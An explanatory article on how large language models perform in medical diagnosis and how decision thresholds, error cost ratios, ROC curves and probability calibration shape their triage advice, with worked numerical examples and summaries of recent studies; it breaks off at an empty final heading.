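# Large language models in medical diagnosis and how they weigh diagnostic errors

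## What language models do in diagnosis and why accuracy is not enough

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that read and write text. Doctors and patients now ask them which illness may explain a set of symptoms, how urgent it is and what to do next. The strongest models often name the right illness in written test cases more reliably than doctors given the same cases. But giving good advice takes more than a diagnosis. Anyone who tells a person with chest pain to go to hospital or stay at home is also judging how bad it would be to miss a heart attack and how bad it would be to send in a healthy person unnecessarily. A language model that gives such advice makes the same judgement, usually without stating it.

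### How training shapes a recommendation

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first set these numbers by having the network repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous body of text, including a good deal of medical writing. The resulting network can continue any text but gives poor advice, so developers train it further. They often have people compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind people preferred. They also set it problems, grade its answers automatically and reinforce whatever led to high grades. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company uses this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, to get its models to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

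Human preferences and the rewards used in training both affect the medical advice a model gives. The model will tend to send more patients to hospital if the people comparing its answers prefer caution, and fewer if they mark down needless alarm. In *KlinikeBench*, a set of simulated consultations, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one small model under two rewards. One counted only the final diagnosis, and the other also counted the questions the model asked and the tests it ordered. Neither reward specified how to weigh a missed illness against a false alarm. A model trained under either will still tend toward one of these errors when it gives advice, even though nobody chose which.

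### Who acts on the answer

The consequences of that lean depend on who reviews the model's output before it affects the patient's care. When a model supports a clinician, the clinician makes the decision and can overrule the model if it seems too alarmist. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership, April 2026) describes one such tool, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free and intended for the everyday tasks of medical practice.

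A patient who asks a model for advice at home has no such check. People who use consumer services such as ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI released in early 2026, may be unable to tell a cautious recommendation from a careless one.

Models can also carry out steps in a hospital's workflow, such as ordering a scan or arranging an admission, though much of this work is still done in simulation. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes MIRA, a system that questions a simulated patient, orders and interprets tests, prescribes drugs and arranges admissions inside a mock hospital record system. On more than 500 emergency cases drawn from real records, it performed at or above the level of two groups of physicians. In a live hospital, an automated step would apply the same trade-off between errors to every patient, so even a slight bias toward one kind of error would affect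 many people.

### The vocabulary of diagnosis

A 58-year-old man has had a tight feeling in his chest for an hour. If 100 of 1,000 patients with his age, history and symptoms are having a heart attack, his *pre-test probability* of a heart attack, the probability before any test, is 10%. A doctor tests his blood for signs of damage to the heart muscle. The table gives the test results for all 1,000 patients, with figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

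| | Heart attack | No heart attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Test negative | 10 | 720 | 730 |

The 10 patients who are having a heart attack but test negative are *false negatives*. The 180 who are not having one but test positive are *false positives*. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients who test positive, here 90 of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of well patients who test negative, here 720 of 900, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of well patients who test positive, here the other 20%.

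If the man tests positive, he is one of 270 people with that result, 90 of whom are having a heart attack, so his *post-test probability* is 33%. If he tests negative, it is 10 in 730, or about 1.4%. Even after a positive result from a fairly good test, he is probably not having a heart attack. This surprises many people. It happens because heart attacks were uncommon in the group tested.

The same terms apply to a model's advice. If "go to hospital" counts as a positive, a false negative is telling a man with a heart attack to stay at home, and a false positive is sending a man with heartburn to hospital.

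### How well models diagnose on their own

In 2022, researchers were still asking whether language models could answer medical examination questions. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) found in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, could often recall expert knowledge and reason with it.

Comparisons with practising doctors are more informative. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series. One used 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are hard. The model o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%.

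The experiment closest to practice used the records of 76 real patients from an emergency department in Boston. The o1 model and two senior physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three moments: on arrival, after the emergency physician's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who or what had written them, and could rarely tell. On arrival, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission, when more information was available, the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 81.6% and the physicians at 78.9% and 69.7%.

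Another part of the study is relevant to our man with chest pain. The team compared o1-preview's pre-test and post-test probabilities on five primary-care cases with those of 553 practitioners and with reference values from an expert panel. Overall, the model did only slightly better than the older GPT-4, but its post-test probabilities for cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart, were much closer to the reference values than those of GPT-4 or the clinicians. The clinicians' estimates also varied far more than the models'. Five cases are too few to show that models estimate probabilities well in general.

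The paper's result on "cannot-miss" diagnoses, illnesses a doctor has to consider because overlooking them is dangerous, deserves more attention than its headline figures. Using a set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of these diagnoses that each list included. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or the physicians. With at most 18 responses per group, the comparison could easily have missed a modest gain. Still, the model's clear lead elsewhere did not appear among the illnesses where a false negative is most dangerous.

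The o1 models are now two years old, and Fang and colleagues have tested late-2026 models in simulated consultations, where the models had to question a patient and order tests. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of 333 clinician-written cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%. When the scoring also required every essential question and every necessary test, the best result, from Opus 5, was 29.4%. Many correct diagnoses therefore came without all the questions and tests that the clinicians who wrote the cases thought necessary. A single omission fails a case under this rule, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models made dangerous mistakes.

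Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, ran 150 simulated primary-care consultations in Polish. The first diagnosis was right in 78.7% of cases for Kimi K3, 74.0% for Claude Opus 5, 70.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 57.0% for eight physicians. Most of the team work for the company behind Doctorina, a competing product that scored highest at 82.0%, and the reviewers rated the general models separately from the physicians, so the exact gaps should be treated with some caution. Across the physicians and the AI systems, a correct first diagnosis was only weakly correlated with a well-rated treatment plan (0.09 to 0.29). In 23 cases Doctorina made the right diagnosis, but its plan for tests or treatment was rated below "good".

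Sources disagree about whether doctors still manage patients better than language models do. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) holds that doctors remain better at weighing treatment options. Yet on five management cases in Brodeur and colleagues' study, o1-preview scored a median of 89%, against 34% for physicians with conventional resources. That score measures agreement with a scoring key that 25 experts helped to develop, so it cannot settle what a particular patient ought to choose given their fears and plans.

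Developers keep reporting higher diagnostic accuracy, and Microsoft now says its system is more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). Nearly all of this evidence comes from text, and results on images can be worse. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) tested two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on photographs of 200 skin lesions that biopsies had already identified. Each model named about 42% correctly, while an image-recognition network of a design from 2015 named 62%.

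The errors Lynch reports also show that a wrong diagnosis does not always lead to a harmful recommendation. GPT-6 Astra labelled 14 of the 30 melanomas as basal cell carcinoma. This is a serious error, but basal cell carcinoma is also a cancer that needs treatment, so a patient with that label would stay in care. Both models called another melanoma a harmless growth and advised discharge, yet each misdiagnosis counts as one error in a diagnostic score.

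### The same estimate, opposite advice

Suppose two models both correctly estimate, before the blood test, that the man with chest pain has a 10% probability of a heart attack. Model A acts as though missing a heart attack were 20 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital, and Model B as though it were 5 times as bad. If a needless trip counts as one unit of harm, going to hospital has an expected harm of 0.9 units for both models (90% of 1). Staying at home has an expected harm of 2 units for Model A (10% of 20), so it sends him to hospital. For Model B, staying at home has an expected harm of only 0.5 units (10% of 5), so it advises him to rest and see how he feels.

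The two models differ in their cost ratio, which is how many times worse a false negative is taken to be than a false positive. Neither lacks medical knowledge, and Model B still gives weight to missed heart attacks. A short formula converts any cost ratio into the probability at which a model should start sending patients in. Doctors also differ in how they weigh these errors. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that two clinicians can agree on the probability of an emergency and still recommend different things, and that written hospital protocols for stroke and sepsis accept false alarms on purpose.

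Accuracy scores do not show the difference between Model A and Model B. If the test asks for the most likely diagnosis, both may answer "heartburn" and earn the same mark. Scoring their advice does not help much if every error counts the same. Suppose one model misses 10 of the 100 heart attacks among the 1,000 patients and sends in 180 people needlessly, while another misses 90 and sends in 100 needlessly. Each is right 810 times, an accuracy of 81%. A model that told all 1,000 patients to stay at home would score higher, at 90%.

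In AI research, *alignment* means agreement between what a system does and what the people it serves want. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that alignment in high-stakes decisions depends on how a model weighs outcomes as well as on whether its facts are right. To turn a probability of illness into advice, a diagnostic model must trade off false negatives against false positives, and its trade-off may not be the one the patient, the doctor or the hospital would choose. No single trade-off is correct for everyone. A remote clinic and a crowded city hospital may reasonably want different ones, and so may two patients with the same symptoms.

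The same bad advice can have other causes, which call for other remedies. A model may fail to recognize a heart attack and put the man's risk at 1%, in which case it needs to get better at diagnosis. But a model can have the relevant knowledge and still weigh errors badly. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) could read patients' diabetes risk from the internal workings of four models about as well as conventional statistical methods predict it. Yet the models did not reliably adjust their decisions when the researchers told them how serious each error was.

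A model may also invent a fact, such as a normal heart tracing that nobody recorded, and then reason soundly from it. Checking its statements against the record would catch the invented fact but not a bad trade-off between errors, which can occur even when every statement is true. Bias by race or sex is a separate fault, as when a model gives a woman different advice from a man with the same symptoms and risk because she is a woman. A model that treated every patient alike could still weigh errors badly by applying the same unsuitable ratio to all of them. Real failures may mix several of these faults, so telling them apart requires measuring a model's estimates and its decisions separately.

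Anyone who must use such a model, or decide whether others may, starts by working out how bad each of the two errors is and at what probability of illness to act. They then check whether the model's probabilities are reliable and infer from its decisions what trade-off it already makes. A consumer triage tool that missed emergencies serves as a worked example. Next, they can try to change the trade-off through instructions in the prompt and, if the model is open-weight, examine what happens inside it. Ordering another test or waiting is a further option with its own drawbacks. Before a hospital or company deploys the model with the new trade-off, the weights chosen for the two errors need to be compared with those of doctors and patients, and the model needs to be tested with the people who will use it. The hospital or company then monitors the trade-off in use.

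## Setting the probability at which to act

Model A and Model B gave the man with chest pain opposite advice because they used different cost ratios. Each cost ratio sets a *decision threshold*, the probability of illness above which acting is better than not acting. Acting may mean sending someone to hospital, starting a drug or ordering a scan.

### From costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the patient is ill, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. A correct decision costs nothing. Acting is a mistake only if the patient is well, which has probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP. Not acting is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is *p* × c_FN. Acting is therefore the better choice when

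(1 − *p*) × c_FP < *p* × c_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two errors, so doubling both harms leaves it unchanged, and nobody has to measure either one in money or years of life.

| Cost ratio (FN:FP) | Decision threshold |
|---|---|
| 1:10 | 90.9% |
| 1:1 | 50% |
| 5:1 | 16.7% |
| 10:1 | 9.1% |
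| 20:1 | 4.8% |

The man's 10% risk is above Model A's threshold (20:1) and below Model B's (5:1). Ratios like 1:10 suit treatments that seriously harm a healthy person. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, where doctors want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before treating. By contrast, malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable.

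The harm from a false negative is the harm that acting would have prevented. It is easy to overstate because the illness itself can do much more harm. If no treatment changes the course of a fatal disease, missing it for a month may do the patient little harm.

Ledley and Lusted brought this way of thinking into medicine in 1959 with *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, which applied probability and value theory to physicians' reasoning. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the threshold for treatment in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating an ill patient and H is the net harm of treating a well one. Replacing B with c_FN and H with c_FP gives the formula above. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea from treatment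 to other decisions, including referral to a higher level of care, which is the decision a triage tool makes.

### A thousand patients with the same risk

Suppose 1,000 people contact a triage service, each with an 8% chance of an emergency, and the service cannot distinguish between them. About 80 of them have an emergency. If the service treats a missed emergency as 5 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is 16.7%, so it refers nobody and misses all 80. If it treats a missed emergency as 20 times as bad, the threshold is 4.8%, so it refers everybody, about 920 of them needlessly.

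The advice changes at a ratio of 11.5:1, because there are 11.5 people without an emergency for each person with one. Raising the ratio from 11 to 12 changes the advice for all 1,000 people, but raising it further to 50 has no effect. Two doctors who disagree about the exact ratio may therefore still give the same advice.

### Thresholds as points on a ROC curve

A service that can distinguish its patients by risk has better options. Suppose a model sorts the same 1,000 people into four risk groups (the figures are again invented). The last two columns give the results of referring each group along with every group above it.

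| Risk in the group | Patients | Emergencies | Worth referring if the ratio exceeds | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 0.67:1 | 37.5% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 4:1 | 62.5% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 9:1 | 87.5% | 30.4% |
| 1.5% | 650 | 10 | 64:1 | 100% | 100% |

At 5:1 the service now refers the top two groups, catching 50 of the 80 emergencies and referring 100 people needlessly. At 10:1 it also refers the third group, which raises the totals to 70 emergencies caught and 280 needless referrals. The results are the same at 20:1, because no group has a risk between 4.8% and 9.1%.

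A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve is a graph of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. Each row of the table is one point on it. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the service refers nobody, and ends at the top right, where it refers everybody. Changing the cost ratio moves the service along the curve, whereas a model that ranks patients better has a higher curve. In a later article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Lusted valued the curve because it separates how detectable a signal is from everything else that goes into a decision. The area under the curve (AUROC) is about 0.85 here. It describes the whole curve, so it doesn't show which point a model is using.

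The best point on the curve depends on how common the illness is as well as on the cost ratio. In the formula Liu and Ding use, the slope at that point equals c_FP/c_FN multiplied by the odds against illness. With a ratio of 10:1 and odds of 920 to 80, that is 0.1 × 11.5, or 1.15. Adding the 10% group raises sensitivity by 25 percentage points and false alarms by 19.6, a slope of 1.28, so the group is worth adding. Adding the last group gives a slope of only 0.18, which is too low. In a clinic where emergencies were rarer, the best point for the same 10:1 ratio would be on a steeper part of the curve, with fewer referrals, but the probability threshold would still be 9.1%. A hospital that copies another's sensitivity target may therefore end up with a different cost ratio.

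Real decision aids can be compared in the same way. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* includes a study of 2,477 emergency patients, 144 of whom had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). Doctors' judgement had a sensitivity of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 28%. The Wells score, a points system, had 62% and 25%. Doctors using the score instead of their judgement would miss about 10 more clots and raise about 70 fewer false alarms, so switching makes sense only if a missed clot is less than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true difference could be smaller or zero.

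### Deferring the decision

Doctors often have a third option, *deferral*, such as ordering a test, asking a colleague or telling the patient to come back tomorrow. Deferral adds expense, delay and worry.

If a false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative 10 and deferral 0.4, ruling the illness out when its probability is *p* has an expected loss of 10*p*, which is less than 0.4 when *p* is below 4%. Diagnosing it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, which is less than 0.4 when *p* is above 60%. The option to defer therefore replaces the single threshold of 9.1% with two, at 4% and 60%, and deferral has the lowest expected loss between them.

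Increasing the loss assigned to deferral narrows the range of probabilities at which deferring is the best choice. Without deferral, the doctor's expected loss is highest at a probability of 1/11, where ruling out and diagnosing both have an expected loss of 10/11, or about 0.91. At any other probability, one of the two has a lower expected loss. So once the loss from deferral is more than 10/11, deferral is never the best choice.

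A fixed penalty for deferral is a simplification, since a night's delay harms a patient with a heart attack far more than one with heartburn. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer handled tests more exactly by calculating two thresholds from the test's reliability and risks and from the benefits and risks of treatment. Below the *testing threshold*, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the *test-treatment threshold*, the doctor should treat without testing.

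For example, the blood test described earlier misses 10% of heart attacks and gives a false alarm in 20% of well patients. If the costs of the two errors stay at 1 and 10 and the test itself costs 0.05, testing and then following the result has an expected cost of 0.05 + (*p* × 0.1 × 10) + ((1 − *p*) × 0.2) = 0.25 + 0.8*p*. This is lower than the expected cost of sending the patient home (10*p*) when *p* is above 2.7%, and lower than that of admitting him untested (1 − *p*) when *p* is below 41.7%.

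Outside that range, a test is rarely worth doing because its result would not change what the doctor should do. The National Academies describe a patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. If the treatment threshold is 50%, the doctor should treat the patient either way.

### Clinical rules that accept some missed illness

Some health services have written down their thresholds. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), a guideline from the body that sets clinical standards in England, tells family doctors when to refer someone urgently. It uses a threshold of 3%, meaning that symptoms justify an urgent referral if at least 3% of people who have them turn out to have cancer. By the formula, this implies that failing to urgently refer someone with cancer is about 32 times as bad (97:3) as urgently referring someone without it.

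NICE's guideline group chose the 3% threshold by agreement rather than calculating it from a ratio. According to NICE, the earlier guideline had used a mixture of percentages, few of them below 5%. The group wanted a lower figure so that doctors would find more cancers, and it settled on 3% after weighing the clinical drawbacks and financial cost of extra referrals. It used a lower threshold for children but gave no number, and it did not apply the threshold to simple tests that family doctors can order themselves. NICE's *Stakeholder consultation comments table* describes the figure as a pragmatic consensus. NICE openly accepts that some people with cancer will not get an urgent referral under this rule, such as the two who have cancer among every 100 people whose symptoms carry a 2% risk.

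*The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* notes that no guideline gives an acceptable rate of missed acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the unstable angina that can precede one) in patients with chest pain, though most emergency physicians in surveys want it below 1%. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 313 Dutch family doctors on the same question. For patients without typical symptoms, about 70% would accept a miss rate between 0.1% and 1%. Three-quarters also wanted no more than 50 needless referrals for each case found.

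Harskamp and colleagues conclude that clinical judgement alone cannot meet both targets. Clinicians would have to refer virtually everyone to get the miss rate below 1%, and keeping to 25 to 50 needless referrals per case would result in a miss rate of 1% to 5%. They also cite a proposal to accept 2%, based on the testing threshold, which is the risk at which further tests do as much harm as good.

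The decision threshold applies to the borderline patient, while the miss rate is an average over everyone sent home, and confusing the two can lead to a badly chosen target. In the table of four groups, a service working at 10:1 has a threshold of 9.1%, yet only 10 of the 650 people it sends home (1.5%) have an emergency. To bring that average below 1%, the service would have to refer all 1,000 people. The same 10 misses are also 12.5% of the 80 emergencies, so a target of "1% missed" is unclear unless it is defined as a share of the people sent home or of the emergencies.

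### What each error costs in practice

The best-known estimate of harm from false negatives comes from Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*. They multiplied the number of new cases of major diseases by the share that doctors miss or recognize late, and by the share of those errors that end in death or permanent disability. They then extended the result to all diseases and estimated 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year (plausible range 598,000 to 1,023,000). Five conditions (stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, clots in the veins or lungs, and lung cancer) accounted for 38.7% of the total.

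Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, think half a million is closer. The higher figure depends on the assumption that missing a secondary diagnosis is as harmful as missing the main one, which they doubt. They also point out that the calculation starts from five studies in which, on average, 30.8% of diagnostic errors caused serious harm. Two of those studies asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors probably remember the worst ones.

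Other sources suggest that a typical error does less damage. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports errors in 52 of 347 hospital patients and major harm in five of those 52. *Framing diagnostic error* cites an estimate that 5.7% of US emergency visits involve a diagnostic error and 0.3% involve one that leads to serious harm, which is about one error in 19. These studies define errors differently, which partly explains the gap. Still, a cost ratio set as if every miss were catastrophic will be too high for most illnesses.

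Newman-Toker and colleagues counted only false negatives, so their total cannot be used to calculate the ratio between the costs of false negatives and false positives. The OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* puts the direct cost of missed, wrong and excessive diagnosis at 17.5% of health spending, but this figure cannot be used either because it combines both kinds of error.

Excessive diagnosis also harms people. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency defines *overdiagnosis* as the detection of a tumour that would never have caused symptoms or death (IARC, 2020). ecancer's *Overdiagnosis is a major driver of the thyroid cancer epidemic* reports an estimate that more than half a million people in 12 countries were overdiagnosed with thyroid cancer. Most had the whole thyroid removed, and many had further surgery or radiotherapy, without proven gains in survival.

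These people did have cancer, so each of them counts as a true positive on a ROC curve. A model that found every such tumour would have perfect sensitivity and would send many people to surgery they did not need. The remedy is to define the illness to include only cases where acting would help, and to count the rest as false alarms.

### Objections to weighing errors this way

In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) describe ways to try to compare outcomes as different as a death and a wasted evening in a waiting room on one scale. In the *standard gamble*, a person chooses between living in poor health for certain and taking a treatment that brings either full health or death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference, and those odds give the value of the poor health state. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that answers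 shift with the wording of the questions, and that it may be impossible to combine the values of competing parties.

A doctor who refuses to compare the harms still has to send the man with chest pain in or leave him at home, and any consistent policy for doing so implies a ratio between the harms. *Rational decision making in medicine* goes further, claiming that of the theories of choice proposed so far, only expected utility, which underlies the threshold, meets every formal axiom of rationality. Djulbegovic and colleagues are less sure that one theory fits every situation. They cite evidence that theories which include regret better describe physicians' choices, though this evidence doesn't settle how physicians ought to choose.

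Yu and colleagues point to *decision curve analysis*, which compares a model with the policies of treating everyone and treating no one across a range of thresholds. If the model does better than both policies throughout the range that reasonable people would defend, they don't need to agree on an exact ratio first. Deciding whose values should define that range is harder, and it can't be done with a formula.

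Another objection to the formula is that it treats all ill patients alike. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment harms a severely ill patient more than a mildly ill one, so the threshold depends on the patient's condition. The formula can account for this if c_FN is the average cost of a miss. Suppose the man's 10% risk consists of a 2% chance of a large heart attack, with a cost of 40 if missed, and an 8% chance of a small one, with a cost of 5. Staying at home then has an expected cost of 0.8 + 0.4, or 1.2, against 0.9 for going in, so he should go. The average cost of a miss is 12. If every heart attack were given a cost of 5, staying at home would have an expected cost of only 0.5, and he would stay. The average has to be recalculated for any group with a different mix of cases.

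Djulbegovic and colleagues found a subtler error, counting the same harm twice. Their example is a patient who has had a blood clot and may continue taking a drug that helps prevent another but can cause bleeding. If "disease" means having a second clot, the risk of that clot is counted in both the probability of disease and the benefit of treatment, and the formula gives an absurd threshold of 83%. The solution is to treat the tendency to clot as certain and calculate how high the risk of a second clot must be to justify treatment. The drug prevents 81.2% of clots and adds a 4.8% risk of bleeding, so the threshold is 4.8/81.2, or 5.9%, for a patient who thinks a clot and a bleed are equally bad. For a patient who thinks a clot is 22 times worse, it is 0.3%.

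Clinicians hardly ever state a ratio, which is the practical objection to this approach. Djulbegovic and colleagues concede that few use the threshold model at the bedside, even though charts to make it easier have existed for decades. They suspect that doctors still act on thresholds that vary from one doctor to another, and that this explains part of the wide variation in medical practice. Doctors can also give a ratio when asked in familiar terms. The Dutch family doctors had no difficulty saying how many needless referrals they would accept for each case found, and their most common answer was 10 to 25. If that is also the most they would accept to find one more case, their threshold is between about 4% and 9%.

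## Checking the model's probability estimates

A threshold leads to good decisions only if the probability compared with it is about right. Suppose a hospital chooses a ratio of 20:1, which sets its threshold at 4.8%. If the man with chest pain has a 10% risk but the hospital's model estimates it at 3%, the model will advise him to stay at home even though his actual risk is above the threshold.

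### Asking for the probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one, and the number it gives is its *elicited probability*. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a patient in a sentence and ask, for instance, how probable it is that the patient has "moderate or greater structural heart disease". The model has to reply with two numbers, one for no and one for yes. The question needs to define the illness clearly, as this one does, because a question about "heart trouble" would leave the model to decide what counts. It should also leave out treatment, referral and the consequences of a mistake, since any of these could shift the number toward the advice the model would give.

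Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. Stating a belief sometimes changes how people act, and a model that has just written "10%" still has that figure in its context when it decides. In a new conversation it has no record of the earlier answer, so any agreement between the number and the decision isn't due to copying.

Averaging several replies is safer than relying on one. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the replies had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, easily enough to move a patient across a threshold. They also told the models that their score would depend on the squared error of their estimates, a rule under which an honest estimate does best. The estimates of GPT-5, set to reason at length, changed by about 7 points, no more than its usual variation, while those of Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight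 model, changed by 22 points.

Instead of asking for a number, researchers with access to a model's internal scores can also offer it "A. Yes" and "B. No" and read the probability it gives each letter as its next word. On US medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found these probabilities generally better calibrated than the confidence the models stated, though the difference was small for GPT-4o. But the probability that the model answers "Yes" need not equal the probability that the patient is ill, and doctors and patients will normally see the stated number instead.

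### Good ranking with bad probabilities

Discrimination is how well a model's estimates rank ill patients above well ones, and calibration is how closely its probabilities match the actual frequency of illness. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients it estimates to have a 10% risk are ill. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The table shows the 1,000 triage patients from the earlier example, with the probabilities assigned to each group by two hypothetical models.

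| Patients | Emergencies | Actual risk | Model C states | Model D states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 85% | 30% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 55% | 8% |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 35% | 4% |
| 650 | 10 | 1.5% | 12% | 0.5% |

Both models rank the groups correctly, so they have the same AUROC of about 0.85. At the 10:1 threshold of 9.1%, a well-calibrated model would refer the top three groups. Model C refers all 1,000 people, 920 of them needlessly. Model D refers only the top group and misses 50 of the 80 emergencies.

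Someone who saw only the referrals could easily blame the cost ratio for a problem with the probability estimates. Model C gives the same advice as a well-calibrated model with a ratio above 64:1, and Model D gives the same advice as one with a ratio below 4:1.

The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. It is calculated by grouping patients by stated probability, finding the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The error is 0.17 for Model C and 0.05 for Model D. Model D's error is low because most of the patients are at low risk, so the model can't understate their risk by much. When an illness is uncommon, it is better to look at the patients near the threshold than at the overall average.

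### How well calibrated the models are

Early results were poor. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, asked two open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, how likely each of 660 hospital patients was to have sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The stated probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.51, about the same as chance. For heart failure, which 11% of the patients had, the calibration errors were 0.59 and 0.77. They concluded that language models could not provide reliable pre-test probabilities. That was fair for those two models, but both are now long out of date.

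Most studies of newer models instead measure a model's confidence in the answer it has picked. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models 2,000 exam questions and asked each to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The calibration error was about 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and 0.13 for the older GPT-4o. The error also varied by subject, averaging 0.04 for skin disease and 0.14 for social and preventive medicine.

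Two further studies asked GPT-6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, for a probability for every option. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) used 915 difficult published cases with four possible diagnoses each. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions and case vignettes about diseases of the joints and immune system, and also tested two small open-weight models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B.

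| Model | Test | Average stated probability | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 172 rheumatology exam questions | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 915 published cases | 90.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 52 rheumatology vignettes | 81.4% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 172 rheumatology exam questions | 85.7% | 82.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 52 rheumatology vignettes | 66.7% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 172 rheumatology exam questions | 62.3% | 68.0% |
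| Qwen3-8B | 52 rheumatology vignettes | 60.9% | 30.8% |

GPT-6 Sol was somewhat overconfident on the diagnostic cases, but its probabilities were still informative. When it gave an answer a probability of at least 90%, it was right in 91% of the published cases and in all 23 such vignettes. Gemma and Qwen appeared tolerably calibrated on the exam but very overconfident on the vignettes, and on both tests their probabilities barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration on exam questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in diagnosis, even within one specialty. The figures are imprecise because there were only 52 vignettes. The two open-weight models were also compressed versions run locally with reasoning switched off, so their results are weak evidence about the largest open-weight models.

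Extra reasoning does not reliably improve calibration. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models 1,050 cases, revealing the findings in each one at a time and letting the models choose when to diagnose. Turning on reasoning raised the calibration error in all seven models they tried it on. For Qwen3.8-27B, the error rose from 0.31 to 0.74. With reasoning on, the models also answered much earlier, with less evidence, which probably explains part of the increase. For GPT-6 Sol on the 915 cases, reasoning made almost no difference (0.08 with it and 0.10 without).

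Listing options causes another problem, because the probabilities have to add up to 100% even if the right diagnosis isn't on the list. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues added "None of the above" as an option in 18 more vignettes of this kind, and GPT-6 Sol never chose it. Asking about one illness at a time, with yes and no as the only answers, avoids this problem.

These tests of confidence in the top diagnosis hardly cover the low probabilities where most of the important triage thresholds lie. A model may accurately estimate how often its top diagnosis is correct and still be unable to distinguish a 2% risk of a heart attack from an 8% one.

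### Real patients and local correction

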